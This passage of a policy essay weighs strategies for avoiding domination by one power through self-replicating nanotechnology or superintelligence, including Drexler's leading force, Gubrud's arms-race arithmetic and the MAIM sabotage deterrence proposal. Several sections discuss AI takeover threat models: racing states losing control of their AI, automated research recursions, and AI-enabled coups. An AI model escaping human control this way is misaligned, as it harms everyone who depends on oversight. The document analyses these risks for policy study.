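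Somebody would also have to decide whether the shield can be updated. An office that could update it would have power over everyone it protects, as would any thief or faction that captured the office. But if nobody can update the shield, a new kind of attack may eventually get past it. The leader could safely lock the design only if its million years of engineering had covered every possible threat.

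Whether such a shield would be a singleton depends on how much it did. It would satisfy much of Bostrom's definition, because it would prevent threats to its own existence and no state could overrule it. A shield with narrow rules would not collect taxes or allocate territory, so it would fall short of the rest. But the builders would have had overwhelming military power when they wrote the rules, so they could have given themselves a larger role.

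Drexler proposes political protections against this. The leading force should have checks and balances and be open to scrutiny by the public, a free press and independent researchers. He points out that democratic governments can already destroy continents and imprison their citizens, and that people live with this because such governments are fairly tame. But he also warns that states with advanced technology might need neither workers nor soldiers. Governments have so far had to rely on both, so workers and soldiers have been able to help limit a government's power by refusing to cooperate.

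In his account, "temporary" describes the military advantage, which would disappear if rivals caught up, rather than a promise by the leader to resign. A finished shield might make the leader's dominance unnecessary, but that doesn't mean the leader would give it up.

Two of the plan's goals are also in tension before the shield exists. Drexler wants the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory, so that opponents see no advantage in attacking. He also expects the leading force to prevent opponents from catching up. If a rival is close to building assemblers in its own laboratories, the leader can respect its borders or stop the work, but probably not both. Offering to extend the shield to the rival might help, but the rival would have to believe the offer when, by Drexler's account, it had the most reason to strike while it still could.

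### Whether anyone can build such machines

For years, people argued mostly about whether assemblers were possible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that the "fingers" of such a machine would be too thick to work among atoms and too sticky to let go of them. He and Drexler published an exchange of letters in 2003. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, argues that Smalley had disproved popular fantasies about nanotechnology but not the real engineering proposals. Drexler was a party to the dispute, and nobody Open Philanthropy spoke to suggested that the letters had settled it.

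Open Philanthropy's brief review found no scientific consensus. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not think they could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of future systems. It recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Its criticism seems to concern the free-moving assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, and Open Philanthropy was unsure how far it applied to the factories in Drexler's later work.

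The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible, but they disagreed about the details. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, another physicist, doubted that Drexler's favoured route, from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones, could work. Jones attributed slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science, while Drexler attributed it to the lack of agreement about what was feasible and how to get there.

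Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought that a dangerous version might take only a decade with enough money and an agreed path. The others expected it to take longer, but they all agreed that a sudden jump in dangerous capability would be very unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless somebody ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. So a potential second mover would probably have some warning, at least while human researchers set the pace.

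Researchers have since begun to test part of the argument by experiment. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes a method used by CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface. In the inverted version, upright molecules on the surface act as the tip, and the building takes place on a flat silicon chip above them.

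In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules that each carry a pair of carbon atoms. The operator lowers the chip until the pair bonds to a prepared spot on it, then pulls the chip away, which breaks the pair's bond to the molecule and leaves the carbon on the chip. The blog Future Timeline (2026) explains that this avoids having to pick up an atom and drop it somewhere else, a step sceptics had thought would defeat an assembler.

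The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and bonded new pairs to ones already in place. In a four-step sequence that ended with eight carbon atoms, each step succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time. Multiplying the four rates gives a chance of about 70 per cent that the whole sequence works. Even at 97 per cent a step, a hundred-step sequence would succeed only about once in twenty attempts, so a larger structure would need much more reliable steps or a way to repair mistakes.

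Small changes to the tool can make it much more reliable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, where the same kind of molecule sometimes left carbon behind and sometimes pulled a silicon atom out. They got the result they wanted only about 40 to 60 per cent of the time, which limited them to about five steps. They then replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 recorded attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. They could also remove some stray atoms, a first step towards correcting errors.

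Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that these experiments do not amount to an assembler, though they show designed molecules performing a small, growing set of reliable operations. They are still very far from Drexler's proposals. *Nanosystems* describes devices that perform more than a million operations a second, while Cowie and colleagues worked at about −269 °C and moved the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a new image after each. Each molecule delivers its carbon once, so the next delivery needs a new molecule. A large laboratory instrument does the positioning, and nothing in the experiment copies it.

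AI has begun to take over some of the operator's work. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had developed a system that builds custom materials by moving molecules one at a time. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) reported that the system took more than 25 hours to make a single structure with electronic properties chosen in advance. The automation is useful, but its output is far below a factory's.

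The Canadian work is also a reason to be cautious about designing shields by computer. The team calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was very slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon, but the bond to the tool usually broke first. The calculations used simplified models of the real system, and better models may well predict this correctly. For now, a million years of simulated engineering would include many guesses that someone would have to check in a laboratory.

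### How Drexler changed the picture

Drexler revised the technology within a few years. A 1991 book he wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit treats sealed laboratories and limited assemblers much as regulators treat experimental devices and approved products. *Nanosystems* then replaced the tiny free-moving assemblers with roughly desktop-sized factories. In 2006, Drexler wrote that there is "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", which would be needlessly complex and inefficient. He estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less.

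By 2015 Drexler was describing *Engines of Creation* as a book with a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (2015). He said he had never meant that assemblers could build anything at all, though he had used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading. *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (Drexler, 2015) presented the goal to the US Department of Energy as "molecular additive manufacturing", a relative of 3D printing that puts together ready-made molecular parts.

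These changes make an accidental plague of replicators less likely. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that such a disaster would require deliberate design, and both he and Phoenix thought other dangers would come first. Phoenix still thought someone would probably try to make the replicators on purpose eventually. The nearer danger is a factory that makes more factories and then makes weapons, such as new drones or centrifuges for enriching uranium. Drexler suggested designing the factories to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This applies the older idea of a limited assembler to a whole factory, and a rival that built its own factory could leave out the restriction.

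A defence against such factories would have to find buildings, power supplies and shipments of material, so it would look less like an immune system. These things are easier to see than microbes, but they often belong to governments with armies.

Drexler's recent essays on AI also take a different view of the politics. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together twenty-seven articles from two years, treats AI as a resource that people can steer and argues that uncertainty about the future pushes rivals towards cooperation. A 2024 essay listed in Drexler's *AI Prospects* argues that much greater resources could weaken the motives for greed and conflict, even where one side's share still comes at the other's expense. Another from that year proposes "structured transparency", which would use new technology and institutions to reconcile security with privacy and international cooperation.

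In 1986 Drexler relied on a leading force partly because he thought ordinary verification could not cope with microscopic machines and software. He now expects structured transparency to make verification possible. A commenter on *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, paraphrasing him, says better verification could help distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones. Rivals could then build shields at the same time without mistaking each other's for the start of an attack, and neither would first need to get far enough ahead to rule the other.

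## The case that armed rivals with self-replicating weapons need a common authority

Drexler now hopes that better verification would let rivals build up their defences side by side. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that rivals who advance together would be in great danger. He predicted that powers of roughly equal strength would have to race each other and would then have strong reasons to strike first. He also thought it unlikely that one of them would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He concluded that they would need an international security system that all of them accept.

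The argument applies to any second mover that catches up with the first. The two then have comparable means, and Gubrud thinks war is most likely between near-equals.

### Two kinds of instability

Gubrud takes two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if getting far ahead of a rival brings a significant advantage, and stable if the rival will match any extra effort and a small miscalculation does little harm. A crisis is unstable if whoever moves first, by mobilising, seizing territory or attacking outright, gains a significant advantage in the fighting that follows, and stable if the other side can respond in a way that cancels that advantage.

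The nuclear standoff eventually became fairly stable in both respects. A country with hundreds of deliverable warheads gained little from a few more, and could not expect a meaningful victory by using them. But the Cuban missile crisis came thirteen years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and Gubrud thinks the worst of that period came with ballistic missiles, which cut warning times to minutes. This history supports his claim that weapons are most dangerous while they are new, but it is weaker support for the claim that armed equals will end up fighting, since the United States and the Soviet Union did not.

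### An arms race measured in hours

Gubrud imagines machines that copy themselves in perhaps fifteen minutes. Once there are enough of them, they build a second set of machines, which make the weapons. Going from the first copy to an arsenal limited only by matter and energy might take as little as a day, though early versions would be slower and might need vats of fluid or other special facilities. Each generation of delay at the start puts a country at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage.

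Suppose two countries have the same technology and resources, and neither interferes with the other. Each starts with one self-replicating machine, but the second country starts an hour later. Each runs out of resources after its machines have doubled in number 40 times.

| Hours since the first country began | First country's machines | Second country's machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 to 1 |
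| 5 | 1 million | 66,000 | 16 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 69 billion | 16 to 1 |
| 10.5 | 1.1 trillion | 275 billion | 4 to 1 |
| 11 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1 to 1 |

An hour's lead is four doublings, so the first country has 16 times as many machines as the second until it runs out of resources at hour 10. The second keeps growing and draws level an hour later. The first country's best moment to attack is hour 10, when it has the most machines it will ever have and its rival has a sixteenth as many. Gubrud thinks even a few-to-one imbalance might assure the success of a surprise attack. If four to one is enough, the first country's government has half an hour from then to decide whether to attack, and it may do so only because it expects never to be this safe again.

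Turning the machines into weapons would take longer, but the first country would also start that stage an hour earlier. If the work takes four hours at a steady rate, the first country will have a quarter of its arsenal ready before the second has any.

A country that starts an hour late needs an hour to catch up after the leader stops growing, however fast the machines double. Faster replication therefore makes the lead larger without making it last longer. With slower replication, an hour's delay hardly matters. In *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, interview notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Phoenix describes a factory that copies itself once a day and so yields a billion factories in a month. With such factories, a country that started an hour late would have about 3 per cent fewer than its rival while both were still growing.

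The outcome changes if the two countries have unequal resources. If the second country has four times as much to build with, it still draws level at hour 11 but is four times as strong by hour 11.5, so the first country has even more reason to attack early. If the second country has only a sixteenth as much, it also runs out of resources at hour 10 and stays behind by 16 to 1 permanently, so the larger country has no deadline for attacking. Starting first would only have delayed this outcome for the smaller country. Gubrud expects a country that knows it is somewhat inferior to consider starting first. It might begin in secret, and then feel compelled to use its lead before losing it.

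Small differences in technology matter even more. If the late country's machines double every 12 minutes instead of 15, it catches up at hour 5. By hour 9, when it runs out of resources, it has 16 times as many machines as its rival. A country that secretly starts with a thousand machines instead of one gains two and a half hours. Neither government would know the other's doubling time or starting stock exactly, so even the one that started first could not be sure it was winning.

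The assumption that neither side interferes is the least realistic. A government that saw its rival start building factories would want to stop them while there were still few.

### Why mingled forces reward the first strike

Each country would want to capture some of the other's machines to study them, and would try to claim what it could of the oceans and space. Gubrud expects tiny machines from both sides to end up mixed together throughout the seas and in orbit near the Earth. In the Cold War, both sides could count on striking back because they could hide missile submarines. He thinks nobody could hide anything that large from so many tiny sensors spread everywhere.

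When rival forces are mixed together, whoever attacks everywhere at once has the advantage. The attacker can send out a coded order shortly beforehand. The victim's machines may fire back automatically when they detect an ambush, but their alarm can't travel faster than light, and they need time to process it and pass it on.

As rivals build more machines, they have less time to respond to an attack. A thousand times as many machines in the same volume would be about ten times closer together, so a weapon of a given speed would arrive ten times sooner. If opposing machines were 10 metres apart and their weapons travelled at a kilometre a second, a strike would take a hundredth of a second. Light travels only about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a warning could not cross the Pacific before the strike landed. The arms race therefore makes a crisis worse, because each doubling in the number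 of machines leaves less time to check whether an alarm is real.

Borders would keep forces on land further apart, but Gubrud still expects very fast missiles to do enormous damage in the first minutes of a war. Settlements far out in space might eventually be beyond the reach of a first strike. But he doubts anyone could escape there early, because a country that tried to seize an empire in space would provoke a war and might be the first target.

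This half of the argument also applies to weapons that don't copy themselves. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control describes rival swarms of autonomous weapons operating close together in a crisis, when a coordinated attack by one could wipe out the other in seconds. Jürgen Altmann, who has written with Gubrud on military nanotechnology, and Frank Sauer reach a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Drawing on the Cold War and on experience with remotely controlled weapons, they expect autonomous weapons to spread, set off an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate.

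Self-replication might make a first strike less decisive. Suppose an attack destroys nine-tenths of a country's machines but leaves enough energy and raw material to rebuild them. If the remaining machines can double in number every fifteen minutes, the country can replace its losses in about 50 minutes. An attacker would therefore have to destroy the factories at home as well, or follow up its first success before the country could rebuild.

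Mike Treder, the other co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), expected a long war for a different reason. Treder's *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (2006) points to the American Civil War and the two world wars, in which opponents of similar strength fought for years. Treder thought a war could last a relatively long time and kill billions if both sides had molecular manufacturing. If only one side had it, the war might end very quickly and leave the victor "in total command of the world". Gubrud, by contrast, expects a war between equals to be inhumanly fast. The disagreement matters because a government that expected a long and ruinous war would have less reason to start one.

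### What a leader could do with a few years

A single dominant power could prevent this confrontation by keeping everyone else from acquiring the technology, but Gubrud doubts that any country will be able to do so for long. The cost of reaching molecular manufacturing rises steeply the earlier a country tries to do it. The United States, for example, would need to spend a great deal to arrive a few years before its closest rivals. Countries that could not afford such a programme might still arrive soon afterwards, when the work had become cheaper. The leader would have at most a few years to impose a world order that prevents the rise of a competitor.

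If machines double every fifteen minutes, then within a few years a leader whose rivals had no such machines could exhaust its resources, study the results and replace its whole arsenal many times. Gubrud accepts that a country with a large enough lead could disarm everyone else, perhaps with few casualties if nobody used nuclear weapons.

He doubts whether a country will get that far ahead and whether its leaders would act if it did. They might lack the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal. Even if they had found a way to disable it, he thinks a democracy would probably be unwilling to start a war with a big country that had done nothing to provoke it. The United States did not start such a war when it alone had nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, other countries would be hurrying to catch up.

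These reasons apply less well to a dictatorship or a second mover. If the first mover is already disarming its neighbours, the second mover's government has the provocation that the democracy in Gubrud's argument lacks, though it might not have years in which to act.

Phoenix gives more weight to the temptation to act first. According to GiveWell's notes, Phoenix thinks it would be much easier to attack with nanofactories than to defend against the weapons they make. A country might therefore act before a rival gets the technology, either by devastating the industries the rival would need or by imposing "massively intrusive surveillance" on it. Such surveillance would be a form of domination even if the country imposing it wanted only safety.

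Gubrud and Phoenix agree about the effect on other countries. From the viewpoint of 1997, Gubrud finds it implausible that any country will ever have such a large advantage. But he thinks other countries will fear that one might, and he considers this fear the most compelling reason to expect a race.

### Nuclear weapons and automatic factories

Gubrud expects nuclear weapons to deter a leading country at first, because early nanosystems would probably be sensitive to radiation and no material structure can survive a nuclear fireball. Later they might deter less. A country with self-replicating machinery could dig deep shelters for its whole population, perhaps within days, and build interceptors in almost any number. It could also send devices as small as insects to disable its rival's weapons secretly. If the rival discovered them, it would have to decide whether they were spies, which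 governments tolerate in peacetime, or the last warning before it was disarmed.

A country that was behind could respond by building more nuclear weapons. Gubrud estimates that any of the larger nuclear powers could build tens of thousands within about a decade using conventional methods. This would prolong deterrence and might keep a technological leader from ruling the world, but it would also make a failure of deterrence more destructive. With self-replicating factories, the number of warheads might eventually reach the millions.

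He nevertheless calls nuclear disarmament an urgent priority, because he finds it inexcusable to leave people exposed to nuclear war when relations between the great powers are good. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If nuclear weapons keep a leading power from using its few years' advantage, a country that gives them up before a common authority exists may have nothing to replace them.

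Assemblers may never work, but Gubrud thinks advanced AI could produce much the same dilemma without them. He called such AI "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, years before the AI researcher Ben Goertzel chose the phrase for a book title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he learned of Gubrud's article only later. People limited the pace of the Cold War arms race, because engineers get tired and soldiers may refuse to fight in a senseless war. If computers could replace people in every task, a government could order its factories and forces into action "without delay or resistance", and its automatic factories could build more factories.

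Ordinary factories would copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers. If their number doubled every six months, starting an hour late would make no noticeable difference, but starting a year late would still leave a country with a quarter as many factories as its rival. Governments would have months to notice a buildup and negotiate about it.

Gubrud is most worried about AI maturing before assemblers arrive, or at the same time. Human-level AI could speed up the design of the first nanosystems, which could then make vastly more powerful computers. If assemblers came early, people might have time to get used to self-replicating factories before the factories could run without humans.

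### Whether equals would race at all

Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum, who cite Gubrud's later work, think such fears may be overstated. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), they point out that only ten of roughly 200 countries have built nuclear weapons, and that just two of those raced each other without limit. Countries constantly improve their forces without starting wars by doing so. States also increasingly prefer precise weapons to very destructive ones. Atomically precise manufacturing could make precise weapons cheap enough to replace nuclear weapons, and so help countries disarm.

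The small number of nuclear powers offers limited reassurance about self-replicating weapons. Nuclear weapons are expensive, which has given most countries a reason not to build them. A government can also be fairly sure that a few hundred will deter an enemy, so the countries that did build them have had a point at which they could stop. Gubrud's self-replicating machines would remove both restraints, because they would make weapons cheap and an opponent's next doubling could overturn any balance. Precise weapons could also threaten the nuclear forces that now deter an attack, which would make a country less willing to disarm if its rival had more of these weapons. Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that governments are more likely to use precise weapons.

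Their reply does expose Gubrud's assumption that countries able to race will do so. He doubts that they would keep arsenals several orders of magnitude smaller than they could cheaply build. Yet he notes that in 1997 none of the declared nuclear powers was building nuclear weapons at anywhere near the rate it could. His argument is strongest for countries that already distrust each other and have begun to arm.

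*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2005) gives further reasons to expect less stability than in the Cold War. Treder notes that a nanotechnology programme is harder to track than a nuclear one, and expects many more countries to have the weapons. A country that can make everything it needs at home will also trade less, and so have less to lose from a quarrel. Treder allows that uncertainty about an enemy's strength could make governments cautious, but thinks it could also tempt them to strike before the technology spreads.

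### What the common authority would do

Gubrud begins with a modest proposal, that countries agree not to mass-produce weapons. He thinks the sheer mass of weapons they could produce is the greatest danger, and a promise not to produce them is easier to check than a promise not to do research. Countries could host monitoring equipment for their treaty partners. They could also ban weapons in orbit and settle who owns what in the oceans and space before anyone can seize it. He wants all this in place while relations are good, because he expects countries to abandon a weak agreement in a serious crisis.

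In the end, Gubrud thinks the rivals will need not just treaties but an integrated security system that would be "in effect a single global regime". Countries would agree on its laws and keep their own local ones. Petersen and Egan, in *Small Security*, a 2002 paper from the US National Defense University, read this as a call for a security system and not for a world government. They saw the beginnings of such a system in the relationships the United States was building against terrorism after September 11, 2001. But those partners were cooperating against terrorists, whereas members of Gubrud's system would have to restrain one another.

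In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, Thomas Vandermolen (2006), a US Navy officer, considers the same choice from the perspective of a likely leader. He warns of arms races lasting only weeks or months, and calls it naive to depend on rivals' stockpiles happening to match, though that might stabilise some conflicts. He rejects a ban for much the same reasons as Drexler. He also rejects rules imposed by the United States, because an American programme working alone could fall behind others that drew on scientists everywhere, and a country that became the only nanotechnology power would be widely resented.

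He prefers an international control organisation that would carry out a plan from CRN. The organisation would develop a secure "nanofactory" in a closely guarded crash programme, then give copies to countries around the world, starting with the poorest. The factories would not make certain products and would self-destruct if anyone tried to open them. Countries that could get most of the benefits for free would have less reason to start their own programmes.

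The plan resembles Drexler's limited assemblers, with an international body as the leading force. It also depends on that body finishing first. Vandermolen calls this essential, but he expects that creating the body would take many years of diplomacy, and admits that keeping its work secret would be "horrendously difficult". If a national programme finished first, its government would have little reason to accept the body's rules.

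In 2003 Phoenix, who was CRN's director of research, thought some kind of international administration would probably be necessary, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). By 2014, GiveWell reports, he had reversed his position and considered open development by hobbyists and academics safer than a secret government project, because progress would be more gradual and a single country would be less likely to gain a dangerous lead. Open development might prevent a sudden bid for domination, but it would also help many countries reach the technology at about the same time, which is the situation Gubrud feared.

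The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed something like a common authority, with nuclear technology under international control through the United Nations. It failed, but as *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* points out, test bans and a non-proliferation regime eventually followed. Those agreements had years to develop. A similar delay would be fatal if the first serious crisis involved machines that double their numbers in minutes, so the precedent is a reason to start work on a common authority before anyone can build such machines.

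### Whether the authority would itself be a singleton

Gubrud does not want a world government, which he says might become a tyranny. But his own figures make it hard to see how a much weaker body could police self-replicating weapons. A cheat with one hidden machine could have a million after five hours and a billion after seven and a half. Inspectors who visited once a day might arrive after the cheat had used up its resources. They would need to watch constantly, and somebody would need forces ready to act within hours. If the machines still required special vats or materials, inspectors could watch those instead and would have more time.

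A body that could monitor every country and defeat any member that rebelled would be close to a singleton, though not necessarily a bad one. Countries that agreed to it in advance would have a chance to write its rules, unlike countries that were conquered. But their consent would not protect them if a faction later captured the body's forces.

In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, CRN's founders, Treder and Phoenix, list both a fast arms race leading to global war and oppressive worldwide government among the risks of molecular manufacturing. They suggest that the technology may require international regulation. Treder also said CRN aimed to prevent both an arms race and a monopoly by any one country, bloc or multinational company. A body representing every country might achieve both aims, as long as no bloc gained control of it.

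Umbrello and Baum share Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton, and call an oppressive global government the worst form of oppression. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks hostile actors are unlikely to create one with this technology as long as enough others also have it and can resist. Gubrud thinks a common authority is necessary because of the danger posed by several independent powers with self-replicating weapons. Members could keep some forces as a check on the authority, but if those forces included self-replicating factories, any member strong enough to resist it would also be strong enough to restart the arms race.

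## The case for stopping a first mover without ruling the world

Gubrud's common authority would have to be able to defeat any of its members, and Drexler's leading force would have to stay ahead of everyone else. Other writers think rivals could stop a bid for domination without any of them becoming dominant. They might wreck the first mover's project while they still can, or there might be so many watchful powers that an attack would not be worthwhile. If either works, nobody has to become a temporary hegemon, and a multipolar order can be stable instead of semi-stable.

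### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the best-known plan of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

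The argument begins with the rivals' reasons to fear a state's superintelligence project, whether it succeeds or fails. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to disarm them all, and if it lost control of its AI, they would suffer too. Assurances do little to reduce this fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the plan's critics, remark that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

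Rivals also have the means to act. Building the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too big and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, so a capable intelligence service can find out what they are doing. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and a powerful state could block it for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. It starts with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step the first mover has a chance to back down. If its government expects this escalation, it should conclude that it will probably lose the project if it tries for dominance, and so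 not try.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect this runaway process. Hendrycks thinks a recursion would take months and that outsiders could detect it, so rivals would have time to step in.

A saboteur needs much less power than a temporary hegemon. It does not have to govern anyone or hunt machines across the planet, and a state that is well behind in AI can still have good spies and missiles. Each power can also sabotage the other, so neither dominates. But sabotage works only while the first mover depends on facilities that its rivals can find and reach. Once the first mover has forces that copy themselves in many places, the second mover has to search the whole world, as a temporary hegemon would. Two or three great powers might also forbid a smaller country from having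 its own superintelligence, which would seem to that country somewhat like being ruled by them jointly.

### What sabotage depends on

Rivals must be able to see and damage each other's projects. They also need a rough understanding of what would provoke an attack, and some way to keep an attack from turning into a general war. Critics have found problems with all of these requirements.

States can watch chips, electricity and data centres, but these are imperfect signs of AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Better algorithms had let the company do more with less hardware, and spies who count chips could miss the next such breakthrough. They could also raise a false alarm if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing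 service and American analysts mistook this for a rush to build superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose that five out of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence service correctly classifies 90 per cent of the bids and 90 per cent of the harmless projects. It will flag four or five of the bids and nine or ten of the harmless projects, so about two thirds of its warnings will be wrong.

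Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that this is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it may not be able to see it until inspectors are in. It could threaten unrelated targets until the other side lets inspectors in, but that is blackmail, which states have reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with ordinary spying and later develop into a system of inspection.

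The line that nobody may cross is also hard to draw. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI usually improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, foresee a "salami slicing" problem, in which no single step is big enough to justify bombing. Abecassis adds that fully automated research is about the latest point at which a rival could react, and that recursive self-improvement might be over before anyone had identified it. He would draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in large data centres, and accept a delay to some of the benefits of AI.

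Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a warning can deter without setting an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. An important difference is that a country knows when its power grid fails, but may not know when a rival has just automated the last tenth of its AI research.

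Even a well-timed attack might not stop a determined project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one saved before the attack. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone. A state that gave up its project would lose roughly what it would lose in a successful attack, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to stop would show other states what it intended.

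Abecassis has seen American and Chinese teams sabotage each other in tabletop exercises. Both sides kept developing AI, only more slowly, and he has not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped the work. He counts this against MAIM, because a state that hopes to secure itself forever will not give up over a delay. But a delay might be enough for several powers to survive. If the first mover is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, its rival catches up and nobody has taken over the world. A defender of MAIM made a related point in reply to Wildeford and Delaney, saying that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap. However, sabotage restores the balance only if it sets the leader back more than its rival.

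Wildeford and Delaney also suspect that fear of escalation would deter the saboteur. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could push them towards that choice by hardening its AI facilities, hiding its progress and committing in advance to massive retaliation. A government that meant to take over the world would do the same things. Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

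Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which states would watch each other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity and attack too readily. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might attack by mistake, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than their plan. They argue that the plan would at least give states warnings to issue and smaller steps to take before a war. They also think critics lean too heavily on the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation and so could work even if nobody could prove who had done the damage. They liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike China and the United States, however, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

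The arrangement is meant to last for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. A later proposal would put most of the world's best AI chips into a few jointly run facilities and give every member country a way to halt dangerous work there. Many countries could then veto a first mover, but anyone who captured the facilities would have most of what a first mover needs.

### Whether racing defeats itself

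Sabotage would be unnecessary if no government wanted to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a well-informed government should not want to. They start from two assumptions made by people who think the United States must reach superintelligence before China does: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They then ask what would happen to a country that raced under these assumptions.

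A first mover's rivals might go to war. If American superintelligence could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the work was complete, perhaps with conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but its size would make it hard to hide. China could steal the results and keep up if the project's security were poor, but if security were very good, it could keep up only by force. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close, and either side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

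If the racing country avoided a war, it might still lose control of its AI. A military advantage is decisive only if it appears faster than others can copy it, so the AI would have to improve extremely quickly while the country gained that advantage. Its makers would then have very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. If they did keep control, the few people in charge could use the AI to stage a sudden coup, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in America.

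A government that believed all this would rather that nobody raced. It might still race if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with numbers for how well a state does in each case. Payoffs that fit their description look like this:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

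(Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did and so contradicts their own account.) If the state thinks there is a chance p that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above a half. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspectors need not be perfect when the dangers of a race are this large, because a state needs only a little trust in its rival for holding back to be the better choice.

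The result depends on the payoff to a state that races alone, which is 2 here. If a government values that outcome at 12 instead, it does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government might well value it that highly if it was confident that it could avoid a war and control both the AI and its own generals. A race can start even if some governments are wrong about this. RAND has built a mathematical model of the race in which each side weighs the benefits it sees in arriving first against the risks, and says in its newsletter that a prisoner's dilemma could result.

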